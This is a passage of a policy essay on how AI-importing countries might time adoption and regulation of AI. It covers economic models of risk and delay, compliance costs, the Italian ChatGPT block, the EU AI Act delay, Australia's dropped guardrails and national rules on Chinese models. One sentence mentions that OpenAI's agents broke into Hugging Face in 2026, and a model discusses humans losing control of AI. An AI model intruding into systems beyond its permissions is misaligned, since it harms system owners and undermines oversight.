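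An importing state can also let other countries adopt a system first and study what happens to them. Harms that only appear in use then come to light over time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, before the importing state has adopted the system itself. Waiting can reveal software flaws and perhaps effects on pupils, but not failures in Kiswahili or mistakes about Kenyan law, which nobody will find until Kenyans use the system.

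For such local harms, a small trial is the obvious compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can wait, deploy AI fully or run a limited pilot. Full deployment ties the firm to a design based on today's AI, so it benefits from only part of later progress. A pilot costs less and teaches the firm how to use AI, but is worth paying for only if those lessons improve what the firm can do later. The firm must also be free to stop, which a ministry would not be if it dismissed the staff who ran its old system when its pilot began.

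### A limit on the speed of scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator about the dangers. It also gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or loses less if it fails.

They find that the regulator should cap how far the technology can scale in each period and raise the cap as evidence of safety comes in. Of all the rules they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however reckless it is. The company is always at least as keen to expand as society would be, and the cap holds it back. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it must have a reason for caution that society would share, so the regulator can leave it alone.

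The cap is also the only such rule that the regulator would never later want to abandon, which matters because governments can rarely bind their successors.

The guarantee does not protect against the regulator's own mistakes. The regulator sets the cap using its estimate of how likely and how bad the harm is, so if the estimate is wrong, the cap is wrong too. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should decide it. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm.

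A country that imports AI can limit how fast its own public services adopt it, even though it cannot limit how fast an American company trains models. A benefits agency might let AI handle 5% of claims in the first year and, if an audit of that year finds few wrong decisions, 20% in the second.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The models discussed so far cover harms that a country would survive. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, though he calls the risk figures "completely made up".

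Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Continuing with AI makes sense as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is above six. With 10% growth, the ratio is 10 at a 1% risk, so AI is worth using, but it falls to 5 at a 2% risk, and the best choice is to stop immediately.

As people get richer, they value another year of life more and extra consumption less, so at some point they should stop even at 1% risk. When they should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should go on for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious but fairly standard assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have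 run a 4% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the acceptable risk is extremely sensitive to this assumption.

The acceptable level of risk depends more on whether AI lengthens lives than on how much it raises incomes. In a second version of the model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Under the cautious assumption, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth, but up to 29% if AI also halves the yearly death rate.

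Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk, because extra consumption means more to them. Under the cautious assumption, a year of life in a country with half of America's consumption is worth only 2.5 times a year's consumption. At 2% yearly risk, Americans should stop at once, while people in the poorer country should continue for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. But extinction would kill the Americans too, and a country can use this kind of calculation to work out what it would prefer, but not to decide whether it may impose that preference on everyone else.

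Producer states could also try to slow AI down just enough to make it safer. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a government that promises to keep the monthly risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI under a ceiling. It also promises to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a rival does not take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

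In the paper's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so that research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take about 17 months. The government has 30 months, which is the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work takes longer than 30 months, and no policy can both make the model safe enough and stay within the permitted delay.

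If safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, one policy that can keep them is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop the models at the original pace. At 69%, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing development by limiting its computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models spend longer in use before development is complete.

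The 75% is one group's judgement, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. The main lesson, that extra time reduces risk only if somebody uses it to make the systems safer, also holds at lower figures. For the same reason, a ministry doesn't reduce risk by postponing an AI project for a year without testing anything.

### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

The strict form of the precautionary principle bars a technology until someone shows it is safe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes a position close to this on extinction. It recommends slow development until the risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century, because extinction is permanent. The 2023 pause letter, which Gans quotes, called for AI systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

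Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, adoption is justified if the expected gains exceed the expected losses. The simplest form compares adopting now with never adopting.

The table compares the two approaches using Acemoglu and Lensman's model and the invented numbers from above, with a 20% initial chance of disaster and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Each figure is the total value today, on a scale where the old technology currently produces 1 a year.

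| Policy | Damage 1.5 times output | Damage 5 times output |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Wait until the chance of disaster is below 0.1% (about 55 years) | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Wait as long as the model recommends (about 6 or 18 years) | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| Adopt at once | 49.3 | 31.8 |

Simple cost-benefit analysis would justify immediate adoption in both columns, since 49.3 and 31.8 are both more than 25. With the smaller damage, adopting immediately loses only about 2% of the total value, while strict precaution loses much more. With the larger damage, adopting immediately loses nearly a third of the available value, and even waiting 55 years would be better.

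Cost-benefit analysis that includes the option of waiting therefore supports some precaution, and more when the possible damage is large and hard to reverse. It supports waiting for near-certainty only if the possible loss is enormous, as with extinction. If only use reveals the harm, as Gans assumes, a country that waits for proof of safety before using AI will never produce that proof, so strict precaution would never end.

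Regulators face the same timing problem with their own rules. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, warns that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may lose the ability to govern the technology if they act too late. It recommends building regulatory capacity now. Inspectors who can test a model and stop its use are valuable whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

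### What the models omit for an importing state

Unlike models of races between countries, none of these models includes a rival that responds. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can return to the old technology, which remains as productive as before. But if foreign competitors adopt AI and cut their prices, a country's old methods earn less. If this reduced the value of the old technology in the first example from 1 to 0.9, the tolerable chance of disaster would rise from 7% to 11%, even though the new technology would be no safer.

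Harms also cross borders, since a ban does not stop criminals from using an open-weight model. A government weighing a delay should therefore count only the harm the delay would prevent. For most importing states, this excludes nearly all the extinction risk in Jones's model, because one small customer hardly affects how fast the leading companies develop AI. But if every small customer reasons this way, their combined spending helps pay for that development.

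The models assume that a country can keep the new technology as long as it likes, but an importing state may lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. The danger then is that the country can no longer run the old technology either. Keeping trained staff and a working alternative protects it whether or not it loses access, so this spare capacity is worth more to an importing state than the models imply.

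Finally, the models measure all harm in units of output. Jones can put a price on a year of life because economists have studied what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. There is no comparable evidence of how much it is worth to a country to teach its schoolchildren a true account of its history, or to have a benefits office treat a minority fairly. Acemoglu and Lensman also add up everyone's gains and losses, so a small saving for millions of people can outweigh the ruin of a few hundred families whom a system wrongly accuses of fraud.

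A government could invent a price for such things, but the answer would depend mostly on the price it chose. It could instead decide which harms it will not accept whatever the economic benefit, rule out systems that cause them, and use the models to decide how fast to adopt the rest. Legislators would still have to choose which harms to rule out, and ruling out every conceivable harm would amount to strict precaution again.

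## Whether safety rules cost a country its AI industry

Legislatures need safety rules to rule out certain harms, but critics object that these rules will drive AI companies away. They argue that the rules make AI more expensive to build and sell, so companies invest in other countries or launch their products there first. They conclude that the country that acted alone loses more than it gains in safety, because the other countries have no reason to copy its rules.

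The argument that safety rules make a country less competitive in AI has already influenced policy in Europe and Australia. The potential losses differ by country. A country that produces AI could lose its developers. One that imports AI has few developers to lose, but it could miss out on data centres, start-ups that build applications, and early access to new models.

### What compliance costs

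Before the EU passed its AI Act, the European Commission made fairly low estimates of what companies would pay to comply. It expected a company with a high-risk system, meaning one that can endanger people's health, safety or rights, to pay at most about €10,000. Some would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. The Commission expected only 5 to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk.

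These figures are based on companies having official technical standards to follow, but the standards are late. In 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to prepare early. It asked how much more they would pay without standards, and calculated an average increase of 34%. The Commission appears to have counted the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. The average among those who gave a figure is about 57%. However, the survey had only 44 responses, and a company that wants a delay has a reason to give a high figure.

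Even with a 57% increase, compliance would cost less than €30,000, which is significant for a firm with five employees but negligible for Google. The actual cost may be higher, since the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

Rules can also help employees who want to make their company's products safer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, finds that such staff often win budgets by pointing to existing or expected regulation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the EU's rules turn apparent burdens into competitive advantages. That can happen if buyers want safe systems and cannot recognise them without a certificate, but if buyers mainly want the cheapest system, certification just adds to a company's costs.

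### Whether companies invest less or launch later

Most of the AI Act is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on investment. The closest evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European and American technology start-ups before and after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect. Relative to American start-ups, European ones closed about 18% fewer funding deals afterwards, and their average deal raised about 40% less. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It estimates that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones.

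These effects are large, but the investment study covers only the first few months of GDPR, when investors were least sure what the law required. The findings also apply only partly to AI safety rules, because GDPR covers nearly every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act's strictest duties cover a small share of applications. A start-up whose only product is a high-risk system might suffer just as much, but a rule that covered only frontier models would affect a few very rich companies.

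Neither study shows that companies moved abroad, and GDPR and the AI Act give them little reason to, because both laws apply to what a company sells in Europe, wherever it is based. A start-up that moves from Paris to San Francisco still has to comply unless it gives up its European customers. A law that applied based on where a company trains its models would give developers a much stronger reason to leave.

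Laws about sales can lead a company to delay a launch. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for months, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. A country that imports AI and has a small market should worry about this more than the EU does, because a developer loses little by not selling there.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 was an unintended test of what a country loses when an AI product is unavailable. The country's data protection authority imposed the block at the start of April, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data. It ended about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

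Two teams studied how the block affected programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, by comparing changes in activity in Italy with changes in countries without a block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked at the first few days, while Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, looked at four months.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
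|---|---|---|
| Programmers | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the block and four after | Eight weeks before, four weeks of the block, four weeks after |
| Overall effect of the block | None on experienced programmers' total output, but slightly less routine work | Output down 6.4%, use of new programming languages down 8.4% |
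| Effect on beginners | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, then less | The largest loss of output |

The studies disagree most sharply about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down because they struggle to spot its mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues reply that a few days are too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their longer period is more convincing on that point, but it also leaves more time for something unrelated to change in Italy and not in France or Portugal.

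An early version of the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two days. The researchers have since replaced that version, so they no longer support the figure.

If the 6.4% figure is right, Italian programmers lost about half a percent of a year's output during four weeks without ChatGPT. Many could still use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, or get around the block. The same block would probably reduce output more today because programmers now use AI for much more of their work. But the experiment measures the effect of suddenly removing a product, which is far more drastic than requiring its developer to test it. It also doesn't measure how much the block improved Italians' privacy.

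### A race between careful and careless developers

A rule that slows every company down can still leave them all better off. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of a race to show when this happens.

In the simplest version, two companies work through a series of steps toward a dominant AI system. The first to finish wins a large prize, and if they finish together, they share it. A careful company pays for safety work and moves at speed 1. A careless company skips that work and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

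If the prize is large and close, the cost of the safety work hardly matters. Suppose that two careful companies racing each other earn 1 each per unit of time. Two careless companies finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns s(1 − p). Both companies are therefore better off being careful if

p > 1 − 1/s

But a careless company that races a careful one wins the whole prize instead of half. It earns 2s(1 − p), and its careful rival earns nothing. Carefulness spreads only if it pays better against an even mix of careful and careless rivals, which requires 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or

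p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a company 50% faster, these two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, companies are careless even though they would all earn more if they were all careful.

| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | One of each (careless, careful) | Effect of a safety rule that binds both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 each | 1.2 each | 2.4 and 0 | Lowers their earnings |
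| 60% | 1 each | 0.6 each | 1.2 and 0 | Raises their earnings |
| 90% | 1 each | 0.15 each | 0.3 and 0 | Changes little, because carefulness spreads anyway |

At a 60% chance of disaster, each company earns more by being careless whatever the other does, so both are careless and earn 0.6. If a rule made both be careful, each would earn 1. If only one company's country has the rule, that company's earnings fall from 0.6 to 0 and its foreign rival's rise to 1.2. This is the strongest case for the argument that safety rules hurt a country's competitiveness, but it equally supports agreeing on the rule with the other country.

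Han and colleagues find that rules help in a wider range of cases when more companies are in the race, because one careless company is enough to beat all the careful ones.

The advice can reverse when the prize is many years away and companies depend mainly on income from each step. In one example using the paper's figures for income and safety costs, inspectors catch half of all violations, and a company they catch loses its income from that step. If the chance of disaster is 10%, more companies become careful, even though two careless companies would earn about a third more than two careful ones. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases governments should inspect less and encourage risk-taking.

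That conclusion depends on the model's measure of social welfare, which is the companies' average earnings. A disaster that hurts the public doesn't reduce welfare in the model unless it also hurts a company in the race. A rule that lowers welfare in the model could therefore be well worth having in reality, especially for a country that imports AI, where a disaster can hurt citizens even though no local company is in the race.

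The model also assumes that a careful company earns nothing from the prize even if its careless rival has a disaster, which may make rules look more useful than they are. If any company that avoided disaster could still win, the range in which rules help would shrink from 33–78% to about 58–59%, because being careful would often be more profitable even without rules. But a serious accident might discredit the whole industry, careful companies included, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power in several countries. Since nobody knows the real values of p and s, a regulator can use the model to identify what it needs to find out, but not to decide whether AI needs a particular rule today.

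### Whether a large market's rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that foreign companies often cannot ignore a country's rules, so the country that sets them is not acting alone. If a market is too large to give up and making two versions of a product costs more than making one, companies follow the strictest rules everywhere. They may then ask their own governments to adopt the same rules, so that local competitors have to follow them too.

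This argument fits rules about how developers build models best, and those rules should spread further than rules about how people use them. Developers train a model once for the whole world, so a European rule about testing it for dangerous abilities would also protect people in Kenya. But a developer can easily add a filter or warning label, or switch off a feature, in just one country.

So far, looser rules have also been spreading. *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes Australia as the latest of several places to respond to fears that regulation deters investment. The Trump administration has threatened to retaliate against EU digital rules that reduce American companies' revenue, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). Such threats suggest that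 the rules affect companies abroad, but they also make the rules harder for the EU to keep.

### The EU's delay to its AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The rules would apply only once the necessary standards and support tools were ready, which would give companies up to 16 more months to comply, according to the Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025). The Commission expected its digital proposals, which also covered privacy and cybersecurity, to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029.

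Parliament approved the AI part by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The final law sets fixed dates for the rules on high-risk systems, which will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to systems built into products from August 2028, a year later than planned. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) justifies the law by the need for legal certainty and competitiveness, and traces it partly to a 2024 report on Europe's economy by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. The law also tightened some rules, for example by banning AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

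The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year, or about 0.002% of the EU's GDP. More than half of that came from dropping a duty to train staff in AI, which officials assumed would cost each company €1,000. The delay accounted for €68 million to €204 million. Savings this small will not decide whether Europe has an AI industry. If the rules do serious economic damage, they do it by keeping companies from building products or launching them in Europe, which these estimates leave out.

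The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, objects that the European Commission counted the savings from its proposals but not the drawbacks. For example, the Commission proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. This would save about €100 per company but could make violations harder to find. Companies that had already prepared for the August 2026 deadline may have to pay to adapt again. The centre also warns that looser rules could strengthen the large American companies, which have the lawyers to exploit loopholes.

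By contrast, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

The missing standards are a better reason for the delay than competitiveness is. In the Commission's consultations, companies complained most about the lack of standards and guidance, and a rule that nobody knows how to follow adds cost without adding much safety. Once the standards are available, this reason will no longer apply, and if the EU postpones the rules again, it will need evidence that complying with them costs more than they are worth.

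### Australia's retreat from mandatory guardrails

In 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. They would have required risk-management plans, tests, complaint procedures and outside assessments, according to the news site Region (2025). Large technology companies objected.

In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails and passing AI-specific laws only as a last resort. The Commission estimated in its interim report that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and raise labour productivity by 4.3%, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*.

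The government dropped the guardrails that December in its National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws such as consumer protection. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, call this a "major reversal". The plan also aims to make Australia a leading destination for data centres, according to Information Age's *National AI Plan takes light touch regulatory approach*. But the guardrails concerned how developers manage and test risky systems, which has little to do with where companies build data centres. Cheap land and electricity probably matter more.

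The A$116 billion is an estimate of how much AI could add to Australia's economy. IANS reported that strict regulation could cost the country that much, which would be true only if the rules eliminated the entire gain. If, for example, high-risk uses produced a fifth of the gain and guardrails reduced that fifth by a tenth, the loss would be A$2.3 billion over ten years.

A single failure can cost a similar amount. Robodebt, an automated Australian welfare system that did not use AI, unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Existing law eventually stopped it, which supports the government's approach, but only after the system had run for years. Guardrails requiring testing and a complaints procedure might have exposed the error sooner.

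The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* calls the projected gains from AI speculative and notes that they leave out the cost of misuse and of failed regulation. It adds that companies hold back when unsure what the law requires, so a lack of specific rules can also slow adoption. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* calls for opportunities and risks to be assessed with equal rigour.

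The Productivity Commission kept its advice in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, warning that "poorly designed regulation could stifle the adoption and development of AI". That is a sound reason to design rules well. Showing that Australia was right to drop these particular guardrails would require estimates of both what they would have cost and the harm they would have prevented.

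### Whether citizens want speed or caution

Loosening AI safety rules to compete goes against public opinion in the United States. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy foundation, about 80% of people wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development even if it meant fewer rules.

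Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and 70% said AI needs regulation. In Australia, 77% said so, and only 30% considered existing laws and safeguards adequate. A few months later, the Australian government decided to rely on those laws and safeguards.

Questions like these leave out what people would give up for safety. Someone who generally prefers safety to speed might change their mind if a rule closed a local employer or kept a useful medical system out of the country. The answers are also little help in deciding which rules to write.

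Public distrust matters economically because most countries' gains from AI depend on how widely people use it. If safety rules make hospitals and small firms more willing to adopt AI, the added use could offset part of the rules' cost. But people often use products they say they distrust, so a survey cannot measure the size of this effect.

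## Legal rules on which systems may be sold and used

Surveys suggest that most people want rules for AI, but legislators have to choose which kind. Some rules apply before a system is launched, some while it is on sale, and some only after something has gone wrong. The table gives one main example of each kind, as the law stood in December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers it | Evidence it needs | Who pays | Does it reach open weights run at home? |
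|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before launch (China) | Offering generative AI to the public | The developer's own test results | The developer | Only if someone offers the model to the public |
| Testing before release (United States) | The developer's agreement | Classified tests of cyber ability | The government, while the developer waits | No |
| Duties by level of risk (EU) | A listed use, or the release of a general-purpose model | The developer's tests and records | Mostly the developer | Yes for high-risk professional use, no for private use |
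| Local representative (South Korea) | High revenue or many Korean users | Revenue and user numbers | The foreign supplier | No |
| Suspension after a breach (Indonesia, Malaysia, Italy) | Harm, or a refusal to cooperate | Known cases, or the lack of an answer | The developer, and users who lose the service | No |
| Ban on government devices (Czech Republic) | A warning from a security agency | The agency's assessment | Government offices | No, if the model runs offline from its developer |

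Most of these rules apply to companies that offer a service, so they have little effect on someone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

### Rules that apply before a launch

China requires companies to register a generative AI service with its internet regulator before offering it to the public. By November 2025, companies had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS. Developers face a test of 2,000 questions and must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

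Developers test their own models. This saves the government money but gives developers some room to choose easy questions. CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. A model could then stay within the 5% limit on refusing them and still refuse many reasonable questions about politics.

China's rules exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese engineering firm can run a downloaded American model for its own staff, but it would have to register a public chatbot built on that model. Another country could adopt the registration procedure without China's political requirements. Kenya, for example, could require chatbots to pass a test on Kenyan law in Kiswahili, although some developers might then stay out of the Kenyan market.

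The United States tests AI models through voluntary agreements with developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to qualify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had voluntary agreements to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before the order, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Decoder names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that had agreed.

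The order says it creates no mandatory licence. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, it could not have created one without a law from Congress. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's best models offline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of such action makes the scheme voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but secrecy would make it hard to detect.

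The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An importing state might therefore wait for a model without knowing which rule was delaying it.

Trump's AI framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It therefore does not affect anyone who has already downloaded Kimi K3.

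### Duties while a system is on sale

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and treats others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants and assessing benefit claims. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, but the EU has delayed these duties until at least December 2027.

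Other duties cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 developers of new models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could cause harm on a very large scale, its developer must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The law presumes that this applies to any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that applies 100 billion parameters to each of 20 trillion tokens is just over the threshold:

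6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The European Commission can fine the developer of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw the model, though copies people have already downloaded would keep working.

Open models below the threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only if their licence is free and open. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some users to negotiate separate terms. Kimi K3 has such a licence, and according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot.

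Downloading a model can also change who is responsible for compliance. A hospital that buys a finished system for sorting emergency patients relies mostly on the seller's tests and records. If the hospital builds the system itself from downloaded weights, it counts as the developer and must do the testing and record-keeping. A student who runs the same weights on a laptop for personal use has no compliance duties.

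South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires some foreign suppliers with no office in the country to appoint a Korean representative, who deals with officials and submits safety reports. The requirement applies to suppliers with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. A supplier that doesn't appoint a representative risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. The fine is trivial for a large developer, so the rule mainly influences companies that want good relations with the South Korean government.

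These thresholds may not cover a small developer whose models people download for free. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models and have paid nothing to any of the developers, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If Korean companies did the same, their use would add nothing to the developers' revenue. A Korean company that builds a public service on a downloaded model still has its own duties, such as telling customers they are dealing with AI.

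### Suspensions and device bans

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent two notices to the companies responsible and found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia restored access 12 days later, after the companies added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that the improvements continued.

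The regulators had strong evidence because the images were public, but by then people had already been harmed. British and European regulators opened investigations in the same month, and xAI may have cared more about those, so the case does not show that a block by one or two importing states is enough to change a product.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, without having to prove that anyone had misused the data. The order did not cover copies of the model that Italians ran themselves.

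Many governments, including those of Australia and Taiwan, have banned DeepSeek's services from official devices. The Czech ban of July 2025 followed a warning from the country's cybersecurity agency that Chinese law could force the company to hand over data. The warning covered DeepSeek's app, website and API, but exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

A government needs less evidence to justify banning DeepSeek on its own devices than to justify a general ban, because it is deciding how to use its own equipment and its officials can still use DeepSeek at home. Because the ban covers only government devices, it does nothing to protect the public.

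### The proportionality test

A ban on private use restricts people's freedom to do business and seek information. To decide whether such a restriction is justified, courts in Europe, Canada, South Korea and many other places use a proportionality test with four parts:

1. **Legitimate aim:** the restriction serves a purpose that the law accepts, such as privacy or security.
2. **Suitability:** it helps to achieve that purpose.
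3. **Necessity:** no milder measure would work as well.
4. **Fair balance:** the benefit justifies what people lose.

A restriction that fails any part of the test is unlawful. The table shows how the test applies to two bans that a government might propose to keep its citizens' data from the Chinese authorities.

| | Blocking DeepSeek's app | Banning the same model on a company's own computers |
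|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Yes | Yes |
| Suitability | Yes, although some people will get around the block | No, because the data need not leave the company |
| Necessity | Depends on whether DeepSeek will cooperate | Fails, because the ban protects no data |
| Fair balance | Probably yes, since people can use other chatbots | Fails, because the company loses the model for nothing |

Whether a ban on an AI system is necessary depends on whether the company cooperates. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app, while existing users could continue using it. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and downloads resumed in April, so a permanent ban would have been unnecessary. Italy had a better case for a full block because DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it.

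A government could also ban the self-hosted model to prevent security flaws, propaganda, crime or dependence on China. Each of these aims needs its own assessment, and people have argued about all of them in the American debate over Chinese open-weight models.

### The US debate over Chinese open-weight models

American courts do not generally use this four-part test, but politicians and companies have been arguing about similar questions. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), and the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea. The list restricts what Americans may supply to a foreign company, so it is poorly suited to controlling what Americans download from one. The administration also considered letting American companies host Chinese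 models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. By mid-October, the administration had put no open-weight developer on the list for copying American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China made the fullest official case for restrictions in a joint report on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model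 on a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

The evidence on dependence on Chinese models is mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could replace Chinese models in most other uses almost immediately. The committees themselves accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

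A self-hosted model can still have security flaws. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and that mentioning a subject such as Tibet made severe flaws up to 50% more likely. A bank that uses the model to write software faces this risk even if it runs the model on its own computers. But R1 dates from January 2025, and CAISI found large differences between Chinese models in its tests, so a ban on all of them would be broader than the evidence supports.

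*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing models, then using the results to decide which ones to restrict and for which uses. The legal basis would be the Commerce Department's power over foreign information technology. In 2024 the department used that power to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, arguing that Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. That precedent fits DeepSeek's app better than its downloadable model weights. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and keeps receiving updates from its maker, while a downloaded model can run without any connection to its developer.

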